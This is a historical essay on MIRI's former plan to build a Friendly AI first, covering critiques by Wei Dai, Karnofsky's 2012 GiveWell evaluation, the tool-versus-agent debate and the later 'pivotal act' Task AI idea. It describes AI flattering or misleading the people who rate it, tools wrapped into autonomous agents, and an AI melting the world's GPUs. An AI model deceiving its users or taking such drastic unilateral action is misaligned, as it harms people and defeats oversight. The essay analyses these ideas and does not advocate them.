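The other difficulty is that Wei Dai's proposal, which he posted in 2011, always depended on delaying AI for decades. A child conceived then would be only fourteen today.

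### Warning people and slowing AI down

The Institute did warn people about AI, though Jaan Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. In the same conversation, which the two men published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

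But the Institute did not ask those developers to stop. Wei Dai thought it could not easily do so while it was trying to build its own AI. He added that its example would encourage competitive people to try to build one too, though the Institute's publicity alone may have done that. A warning combined with a call for everyone, including the Institute, to stop might have had a different effect, but nobody of similar influence tried it in those years.

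Yudkowsky had little faith in persuasion. He said in the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not particularly expect this to change, and he summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it".

### Could a small team be sure enough?

In 2025 Wei Dai argued that the plan would have been bad even if Friendly AI had turned out to be easy. He reasoned that an AI design can have "illegible" safety problems, which its makers do not notice or cannot make clear to the people who decide whether to use it, and that a small team could not expect to find all of them in time. In his view, a cautious team would therefore never start its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and starting it anyway would be reckless.

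A rough calculation shows how much certainty the team would need. Suppose that one in ten of the designs that look finished is really safe, and that the team's checks pass every safe design and one in ten of the unsafe ones. The probability that a design is safe after passing is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%.

To be 99% sure that a design that passed its checks was safe, the team would need checks that passed no more than about one unsafe design in 900. The team could not measure how often its checks failed, because it would have no unsafe superintelligences to test them on. Closed review would make this worse by keeping out most of the people who might find a mistake.

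A team that stopped would not have wasted its work, because it could still leave behind theory that others could use. It is harder to say how sure the team would have to be that its design is safe before starting it. That depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. If it thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving without its AI, a design with a 53% chance of being safe looks like a great improvement. If humanity's chance is really 60%, starting the same design is a serious mistake. The team would have to estimate both numbers itself, and a team that is too hopeful about its own work and too gloomy about everybody else's will start too early.

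### Consent

Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world. Wei Dai thought most of humanity would have refused to trust the Institute, or any similar group, with this power if they had known about the plan. He compared his objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal against building a superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", neither of which the Institute planned to seek.

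Hibbard (2003) had raised this objection long before in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, calling it a fundamental error to neglect the role of politics in making AI safe. After Yudkowsky proposed CEV, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the removal of the vague terms he had criticised but complained that the Institute still discounted politics before the Singularity. Samantha, a member of the SL4 list, did not share his trust in the public and answered the 2003 critique by arguing that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

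Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was the closest the Institute came to giving people a say, because the AI would take everyone's wishes into account. This might have made the outcome fair, but it could not let people decide whether to run the risk. The AI would consider their wishes only after a few programmers had started it, and it would consider what they would want if they knew more. Agreement they would give with more knowledge is not consent, just as a patient who would agree to an operation after ten years of medical study has not agreed to it today.

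One commenter who defended the old plan said that concerns about consent and concentrated power were very serious, but that in practice it might still be right to go ahead. This surprised Wei Dai, because the commenter had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The commenter replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. The Institute could always have claimed this exception, because Yudkowsky had believed from the start that someone would build AGI.

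### A bad plan compared with what?

Byrnes conceded that most of Wei Dai's objections described real evils, but saw no way to avoid them. He believed that a superintelligence would require ideas more than computing power, so delaying it could gain only limited time. He thought that even an international laboratory modelled on CERN would devise its own metaethics, miss hidden dangers, give its leading staff a chance to seize power, and expose the world to a risk that most people had not accepted. He expected it to do no better than the Institute, and probably much worse. As he understood it, the case for the Institute's plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, so a critic had to name a better one. Wei Dai agreed that this was a good point and gave his 2011 proposal.

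Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of defence in December 2004, when he told another AI developer on the SL4 list, "Don't defend your plan by claiming that someone else's plan is worse." He repeated his view that a project had to be adequate, not just better than its rivals. The Institute's plan did not meet that standard. Byrnes is right that people sometimes have to choose among inadequate plans, but his comparison is about who should build a superintelligence. It does not show that a charity with a few employees did more good by preparing to build one than it could have by working on amplification or campaigning for delay.

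### What people could have known at the time

Anyone who read the plan at the time could see that it did not ask the public for permission, and Hibbard had complained about the neglect of politics by 2003. People could also have recognised the problem of confidence, since cryptographers already knew that experts approve insecure systems, and Yudkowsky had discovered in 2002 that his own earlier design could have killed everyone. Wei Dai acknowledges that "illegible" is a new term, but people already understood that a small team might miss a hidden trap.

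Both sides also agreed that Friendly AI was at a disadvantage in the race. In his December 2004 message, Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI without Friendliness was "not an easy problem, but easier" than Friendly AI. Nobody knew how much easier. He warned in the same message that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing how to solve it, and that being baffled by a problem does not tell you how many people it will take. This counts against both Wei Dai's guess that ordinary geniuses were not intelligent enough and the Institute's hopes for a small team. As Shulman had expected, the mathematical obstacles to proving that an AI's goals would survive became clearer only when people worked on them.

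No one could have known whether there was time to amplify human intelligence before AGI arrived. Wei Dai considered building AI first a relevant strategy only if AGI was possible within about a century, since amplified humans or uploaded minds would otherwise probably come before it. Children born in 2011 could have had long careers working on AGI safety if AGI was eighty years away, but most of them would still have been students if it was twenty years away.

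Whether delay was practical depended on how people would build AI. Yudkowsky had imagined that a lone hacker might eventually do it, which would make a ban almost impossible to enforce. The leading systems have required enormous data centers, which governments can find and regulate much more easily. This makes delay more promising than it looked in 2001, though that may not last if AI becomes cheap to build.

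This uncertainty was a reason to spread the effort. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested the Institute set up a team or a separate organisation to plan how to use brain uploading and enhanced intelligence for Friendly AI. The commenter expected this to become a clear priority in another twenty years, when it might be too late for some of the preparation. After rereading these debates in 2025, Habryka thought intelligence amplification now looked like a much better bet than building a Friendly AI directly. He said MIRI was now working for an international ban on AI, and that an amplification program might follow the ban.

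## GiveWell's 2012 evaluation and the replies

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, after working at a hedge fund. In its early years it mostly recommended health charities in poor countries, whose results it could check. Its followers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, which had no results that GiveWell could check.

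Karnofsky first gave his view of the Institute in June 2010 in a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that too many people laughed off the subject, but he did not consider the Institute a good place to give. In the comments he wrote that he had discussed many proposals for reducing existential risk, and none had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than ordinary good works, which make people richer and more capable. It also bothered him that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people behind it.

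In a February 2011 interview, the Institute's staff told GiveWell that they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Karnofsky took them to mean that the Institute had no particular use for more money. Its representatives later told him that it did have a use for more, but by January 2012 they had not explained how they would spend the money.

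*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of a call that May and the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for this comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought people could know so little about a bomb that their ideas would be no use to the bomb squad. He concluded, in remarks quoted in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use AI.

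GiveWell had meanwhile started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any kind of charity. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky posted his evaluation on LessWrong. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were his own. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The Institute replied with 13,940 words in a comment by Muehlhauser about his reforms, an essay by Yudkowsky in June and a longer reply by Muehlhauser in July.

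### Would a Friendly AI be safe to start?

Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the Institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its goal was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an Unfriendly AI.

He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His general reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai's warning about mistaken safety proofs and thought it understated the danger. The programmers might translate their values into mathematics incorrectly, or translate them correctly and discover too late that the values were disastrous in a superintelligence. Or the goal might be fine, but the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that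 appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that what people want is complicated but finite, since the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and that the number of traps should also be limited. If humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".

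This answers the claim that the problem is beyond human ability, but the Institute's plan met neither of the conditions that would have let Yudkowsky relax, because the team would be in a race and one wrong guess could kill everybody. Karnofsky's 90% was also a guess, based on experience with ordinary plans, but he had identified the part of this plan that such experience gave the most reason to worry about.

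Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added some dangers. An AI's values might change when it revised its basic picture of what the world is made of, or its builders might prefer an AI that would make them kings of the universe. Muehlhauser argued that the Institute claimed only to reduce the risk, so Karnofsky's objection mattered only if somebody had a safer alternative. Karnofsky, who had proposed an alternative, rejected this reasoning in the comments. He said that even if his alternative was no safer, other people might find one that was, perhaps using technology that did not exist yet.

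### An AI that only gives advice

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that worked the same way. A tool and an agent would both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the data D. The agent would then carry out A, while the tool would display A, its likely consequences and some other options.

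He distinguished this from an "Oracle" that has its own goals and answers questions because people have confined it. A tool would have no goals, and so no reason to trick anyone. He thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could run as one. People could use a tool AGI to work out how to build a safe agent, and could examine what a proposed goal would lead to before any machine acted on it. Earlier work on Friendliness might become unnecessary.

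He was especially bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing about this possibility. It seemed to assume that an AGI had to be an agent, and so to encourage people to build the more dangerous kind. He had heard the reply that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would instead need security measures against such people.

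Yudkowsky answered that building a tool would require nearly the same experts as building an agent, because most of the difficulty was in the tool's internal workings. Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a sketch in code of a tool that looked at every possible action, predicted the result of each and reported the best. No program can look at every possible action, so a real tool would need shortcuts, and these would affect which plans it found. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any cube in at most twenty moves. A tool that could do better would have to be able to do original research and write its own code.

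He also doubted that people could check the advice. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Telling the tool to make people understand its plans would create new problems, because it would then be choosing its words for their effect. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

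Yudkowsky explained the Institute's silence on tool AI by writing that it had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or most other people who had thought about the problem. Most software also acts without waiting for approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because asking a human first would not be worthwhile.

### The argument over AIXI and Google Maps

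In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which would need infinite computing power. He suggested that if somebody found a practical approximation, it could calculate the best policy for a given goal, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. They would automate that last step only after the process had worked many times.

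Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not carry out the first step. It predicts only its own future inputs, and its programmers would not know which parts of its calculations stood for people or houses. They could therefore tell it to maximise a signal but not to improve anything in the outside world. Nobody knew how to solve this problem even in a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

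Any AI would find it hard to answer questions about effects, because it has to know which effects matter. Suppose it proposes a way to free up computer storage that would overwrite everyone's music. It may not mention this unless it knows that people value music. If it tried to list every effect, it would never finish.

Karnofsky agreed that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but pointed out that ordinary programmers kept solving them. He could not have understood Google Maps' calculations, yet it showed him what it predicted and why. He asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each player picks the past cases that suit him. His own example was the winning entry in a million-dollar competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought nobody could easily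 explain its recommendations. He thought keeping parts of his own AI understandable might cause 30% of the trouble in building it.

Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their program chose a film. He asked for examples of software where building and testing had failed and proof in advance had been necessary. Another commenter suggested cryptography and the navigation software of the Space Shuttle.

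Yudkowsky showed that a tool would be neither simple nor automatically safe, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and he said in another comment that he didn't completely deny a difference between the two. People can refuse a tool's plan if they can see that it is bad, whereas an agent may already have carried it out.

### How tools became agents

Tallinn had raised a better objection the year before. He told Karnofsky that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by attaching a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for what to do and then carried out the answer. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected groups with competing tools to face pressure to cut the time their tools spent waiting for humans.

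Karnofsky accepted that such an addition would probably work, but he was more worried about a greedy owner who used a tool to gain control of the world. He thought a sensible owner would leave the master program out. His example was Google Maps, which does not drive your car unless you connect the two. He wrote that connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though driverless cars now carry paying passengers.

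The chatbots of the early 2020s were close to what Karnofsky had imagined. They could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and they did nothing until somebody asked. Their makers improved them by testing them and correcting what went wrong. Developers then added Tallinn's master program. In 2026 an agent is typically a model inside a fairly simple loop, which prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Companies also train their models to work this way, and people routinely run the leading ones as agents because they would rather have a finished job than a plan to approve. A system administrator who read Karnofsky's evaluation in 2012 described doing the same with ordinary scripts. He first had a script answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act without his approval.

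Karnofsky was therefore right that a very capable AI could work as a tool, and that advising and acting could be separate steps, but he wrongly expected people to keep them separate. He was also too confident that a tool would have no reason to mislead. A model trained on answers that people rate highly can learn to flatter them or to sound more certain than it should, even if it only answers questions.

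### How many assumptions did the Institute need?

On the 2011 call, Tallinn said that even an AI built only to answer questions would be hard to keep safe if it could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky called this "just one more assumption". He thought the Institute's work would matter only if there was a hard takeoff and it came from a program that rewrote its own code. He developed this point in his third objection in 2012, arguing that specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that theories from 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that the Institute's work was like designing Facebook before the internet existed.

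He also thought intelligence and Friendliness might be hard to separate. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so they were making it more useful and more intelligent at the same time. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

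A multiplication shows how quickly assumptions add up. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Karnofsky's. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives this century, a 50% chance that it acts on goals, a 40% chance that it arrives suddenly, a 30% chance that today's theory still applies and a 50% chance that its builders use the theory. The chance that all five are true is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 2%.

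None of the assumptions is absurd, but together they make success unlikely. The calculation can mislead in two ways, though. First, the assumptions may depend on each other. If AGI arrives suddenly, there is less time for the theory to become obsolete, so the 30% might rise to 60%, which doubles the answer to 4%. Second, the calculation leaves out other routes to the same result. If AGI arrives gradually and the theory has a 20% chance of still applying, that adds another 2%, for a total of about 6%. Dividing a story into more and more steps and giving each a cautious probability can make almost anything look impossible, including things that have already happened.

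Muehlhauser argued that the case for studying AI risk did not depend on a hard takeoff. He said that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. Even without self-improvement, he argued, the change could be sudden, because people might be able to copy one AI onto billions of available computers. He added that a Friendly AI team would study which research was likely to stay useful and would not base all its work on one forecast.

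This was a good defence of working on AI risk, but a weaker one of the Institute's original plan, which did need a small team to finish first and its AI to determine the future. Karnofsky noticed the shift, and in his reply he separated three missions that the Institute might have: building a Friendly AGI, developing a theory for others to use, or reducing the risk in any way it could. He agreed that his objections had less force against the broadest mission, but said donors would also find it harder to tell whether the Institute was succeeding. He would want the Institute to be more impressive before trusting it with so much freedom. Muehlhauser had cited the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Singularity Summit as achievements, but Karnofsky, who had enjoyed all three, did not think they were enough.

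His forecast that the distinction would stop mattering looks partly right. People seldom use the word "Friendly" in this sense any more, and the Institute's theory had little to do with how companies built the leading systems. But whether an AI's goals match what people want is now a practical question for those companies.

### The Institute as an organisation

Karnofsky also had to judge the Institute's people, because they were attempting something nobody had done before. He liked their sincerity and their willingness to hear criticism, but he thought arguments as important as theirs should have won more impressive supporters. Thiel and Kurzweil backed the Institute, but neither seemed to share its views when Karnofsky heard them speak at the Summits. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions.

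He saw few attempts by the Institute to test itself. In 2011 he had suggested that people with a special understanding of intelligence should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn replied that this was like demanding that the cure for a fatal disease also be good for something else. Tallinn's answer was reasonable as a point about priorities, but it left donors with no way to tell whether the researchers were making progress.

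Karnofsky was just as doubtful about the Institute's claims to unusual rationality. He had read most of the Sequences and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play. He thought successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations would be better evidence. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success. Karnofsky thought it was a strong predictor among people with as many advantages as the Institute's supporters. Muehlhauser conceded that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality.

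The Institute reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, according to a LessWrong user who reviewed its tax forms for *SIAI*, a post about its finances. The loss was equal to 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky considered the theft a serious failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had not seen a satisfactory public explanation.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit, which the Institute did not have. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books, and that this would require donations. The discussion also revealed that the board had expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft. The board reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to the next until somebody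 prosecutes them.

Muehlhauser conceded much of the rest. After reading a draft of the evaluation, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the Institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he listed his reforms as director. Most were standard advice from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and many had cost very little. When he phoned the Institute's advisors after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality" more than a shortage of money. Yudkowsky answered that he had always known he could not run an organisation, and that the people he had hoped would do it had not succeeded either.

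The admission was awkward for an institute that taught rationality, but Karnofsky counted it strongly in the institute's favour. It also supported his view that being able to explain good reasoning was different from getting things done.

### Giving on a tiny chance

Some of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much, because the future of humanity was so valuable that even a tiny chance of saving it would justify a donation. He regarded this as a case of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a problem with multiplying small probabilities by huge stakes. For example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough to make paying look like the better choice.

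In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, Karnofsky objected to acting on a story for which he had no probability, only a feeling that it was very unlikely, because he could not trust himself to name a small enough number. He said he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had good reason to trust the figure.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that a single vote in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a case of Pascal's Mugging. He added that people who cannot name an exact probability may still be sure it is above some minimum. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably place the Institute's chance of success above any minimum.

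Another commenter asked what would happen if a charity that tried to prevent extinction caused it instead. This is the strongest objection to donating because of a tiny chance of saving humanity. If a donation has a two-in-a-million chance of saving humanity and a three-in-a-million chance of dooming it, the donation does harm on average, and the harm is greater the more valuable the future is. The argument from high stakes therefore works only if donors have reason to think the charity does more good than harm. Karnofsky thought the Institute's approach was more likely to increase the danger than reduce it.

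The Institute's leaders did not use the argument either. Yudkowsky and Vassar had rejected it, and Muehlhauser wrote that they thought the chance of a large effect was much more than tiny. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation. Wei Dai asked how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years.

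### Karnofsky's change of mind

In January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were still debating whether to concentrate on dangers that could end humanity (*01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, 2014). Karnofsky preferred to work on global catastrophes more broadly and doubted that there was a sharp line between those and the dangers that could end humanity.

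Later that year GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, which advised the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2016 Karnofsky published an essay about three issues on which he had changed his mind. He now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously, thought more highly of the people and ideas in effective altruism, and put less weight on measurable results and quick feedback when judging projects. The first and third changes removed much of his case against the Institute. He had assumed that if the worries about AI were sound, more experts would share them, but he came to think that many experts had not examined the question closely.

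Karnofsky had not been convinced by MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. Its technical advisors had reviewed several papers and thought the work comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. But few people were qualified to judge such unusual research, and MIRI had been among the first to describe the problem in detail.

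In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave a further $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy was also funding other AI safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. MIRI received more than $2 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020, part of which came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo.

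The main reason for the 2017 grant was that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, although most of the advisors remained sceptical. Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument in 2012, but he now had a qualified outsider's opinion of a specific result.

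## How and why the plan was given up

Over about ten years, MIRI gave up one part after another of its plan to build a Friendly AI first. It never announced that it was abandoning the plan. In 2013 it stopped insisting on building the AI itself, and by about 2016 it no longer wanted the first AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In 2020 it gave up its main attempt to find a new way of building AI, and by 2023 it was trying to stop everyone from building a superintelligence.

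### The mission statements and the 2011 plan

The Institute had begun to loosen its stated purpose earlier. Its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave the purpose as creating a Friendly AI. From 2007, according to Timelines, the purpose was "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to support other people's research. In 2010 it changed to developing "the theory and particulars" of such an AI and otherwise improving humanity's chances of surviving new technologies. Other people can use a theory, so the Institute could now achieve most of its official purpose without running an AI. Tax forms are weak evidence of what people intended, though, since Yudkowsky still said in 2011 that he meant to run one.

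The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which its president, Michael Vassar, introduced that August, had three core strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract more people and money, and run the organisation better. If fundraising grew by $500,000, which would have roughly doubled its budget, the Institute would hire two more researchers, offer prizes for solving important problems, and hold a two-week summer program for students who had done well in mathematics and computing contests. Neither the core strategies nor the plans for the extra money included programming a seed AI.

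### The sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, and in December 2012 he sold the Institute's best-known event, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and would now spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the sale were to go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the Institute had not dropped the idea of assembling one. In Singularity University's announcement of the sale, Muehlhauser said the Institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, but he did not mention seed AI programmers.

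The Institute agreed to change its name as part of the sale, because people might confuse the two organisations. In January, MIRI (2013) explained that it had chosen a general name because researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that its work might change over time.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also rewrote the mission in early 2013. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser called the new wording a compromise. It committed MIRI to research, raising awareness and giving advice, and to building a superhuman AI with "humane, stable goals" only "as necessary". Muehlhauser was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build one, and hoped it would not have to. He noted few people gave a non-profit much chance of building AI first. But he feared the world's elites would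 ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it might be too late to work out the mathematics.

In April 2013, MIRI gave its reasons for concentrating on mathematics (MIRI 2013). Good research on strategy or philosophy was hard to buy, because few people could do it. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's beliefs about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours after MIRI posted it on its blog. Small workshops cost about $5,000 each, so MIRI could test ways of producing research before it hired anyone.

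MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematics, such as the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and philosophy, such as how to extrapolate human values. Extrapolating human values was so confusing that nobody could yet state the problem clearly. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information, but in the meantime it was putting off the question that CEV was supposed to answer. It was also moving away from secrecy, since outside mathematicians could help only with problems they could read about.

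The April post attributed the accompanying cut in public outreach to planning between January and March 2013. MIRI was unsure that more outreach would do much good, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. But according to *2013 in Review*, MIRI had provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when it began negotiating with Singularity University, which had offered to buy the Summit. The offer came before the planning and may have influenced the decision as much as the published reasons did.

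The change produced results quickly, and by its own count MIRI released about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all previous years combined. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept to the same course and left most outreach to others. Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy in 2015 and was succeeded by Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had first attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Soares expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream".

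### From a Sovereign AI to a Task AI

Yudkowsky came to think that the first AI should be a Task AI, limited to jobs set by its operators, rather than a Sovereign AI pursuing CEV on its own judgement. The new plan had three steps:

1. A careful project builds a Task AI before anyone builds a dangerous AI.
2. Its operators use it for a "pivotal act", a single job large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.
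3. People then take as long as they need to decide what a more powerful AI should do. CEV was Yudkowsky's candidate for this later AI.

In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, recalled some of the ideas for a pivotal act. One was to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Another was to copy human minds into computers, where they could work much faster. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, which would still have left the project with rivals, her colleagues said the act had to be much bigger.

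Yudkowsky thought CEV was too hard for a first attempt, partly because it is open-ended, so its makers cannot limit in advance what the AI may need to do. It also depends on the AI already understanding what its operators mean by their instructions, which is difficult to achieve. He thought CEV might be a sensible first target if AGI was unusually far off and CEV turned out to be simpler than it looked. If AGI was twenty years away or less, he preferred a Task AI.

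A Task AI needs to understand much less about what humanity wants, but its operators need to control it just as reliably. An AI able to destroy every GPU on Earth could do enormous harm if it misunderstood the job or didn't stop when it had finished. Wei Dai also doubted that a single act would be enough. If an AI melted all the GPUs, he wrote, people would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. An AI that stayed on guard to prevent this would have the kind of open-ended mission that the Task AI was supposed to avoid. According to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky actually had a different task in mind, which he kept secret. Wei Dai thought it had similar problems.

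Nobody in that discussion could say exactly when the change took place. One participant remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but was unsure of the date. Another, relying on a report they had asked an AI to write, put Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2014 or 2015. The report's best evidence was a page about task-directed AGI that Yudkowsky apparently created in June 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. Both dates could be right, because Yudkowsky could have written about the idea before MIRI adopted it. Some researchers may never have noticed a switch. One who entered the field after 2011 had regarded the Sovereign AI mainly as a test case, because a design unsafe for running the world was probably also unsafe for a difficult task.

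The new plan kept much of the original. Someone careful still had to build a powerful AI before anyone careless did, and that AI still had to be able to stop every competitor. People at MIRI also still expected a hard takeoff and a first-mover advantage. Taylor recalled that they expected a sudden jump in what AI could do, so that even a deliberately limited and inefficient AI would be far ahead of its rivals. It is less clear who they thought would build the AI. Taylor said it was hard to tell how much influence MIRI expected to have, partly because so much of its work was confidential.

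### Deep learning

While MIRI was revising its goal for the first AI, deep learning was changing how other researchers built AI. In deep learning, programmers choose a neural network's overall structure and a measure of its errors, but they do not write the rules it follows. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, in small steps that reduce the error.

The simplest case is a network with one weight, w, that multiplies its input by w. Suppose it should answer 6 when the input is 2, and the measure of error is (2w − 6)². Each step of gradient descent replaces w with

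w − 0.1 × 4(2w − 6),

where 0.1 sets the size of the step and 4(2w − 6) is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. If w starts at 1, it becomes 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.98, and approaches 3. Anyone can see that this network has learned to multiply by three. A large language model has billions of weights, and its makers can test what it does much more easily than they can explain why it does it.

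The Institute's methods were hard to apply to systems trained by gradient descent, because both its 2001 design and its later work on proof needed an explicit goal, which such training does not produce.

In an October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a safe AI would need a very different architecture from the beginning. Dario Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained as a neural network. Yudkowsky was comfortable with a learned component that only supplied beliefs about the world, but much more nervous about one that chose actions, especially changes to the AI itself. He doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a whole AI built this way.

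Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, disagreed. He thought the more technical work people did on safety, the later in an AI's development they could add it. AI companies have since relied on something like his view, training a large network first and doing much of the work on its behavior afterwards. Their agents also choose actions with learned components, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

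### The confidential program

MIRI first tried to work on deep learning directly. In July 2016 it announced a research agenda on making advanced machine learning systems safe. A year later it said it would do relatively little of this work, because two researchers had left and a third was on leave, according to Timelines.

The institute's leaders put most of their hope in a different program, which they began in 2017. They wanted to find a new way of building AI that did not use gradient descent and would let people understand the AI's thinking. This was close to the original plan for a seed AI, since a small group was again trying to design a comprehensible mind from its foundations, though the group now used software experiments as well as theory.

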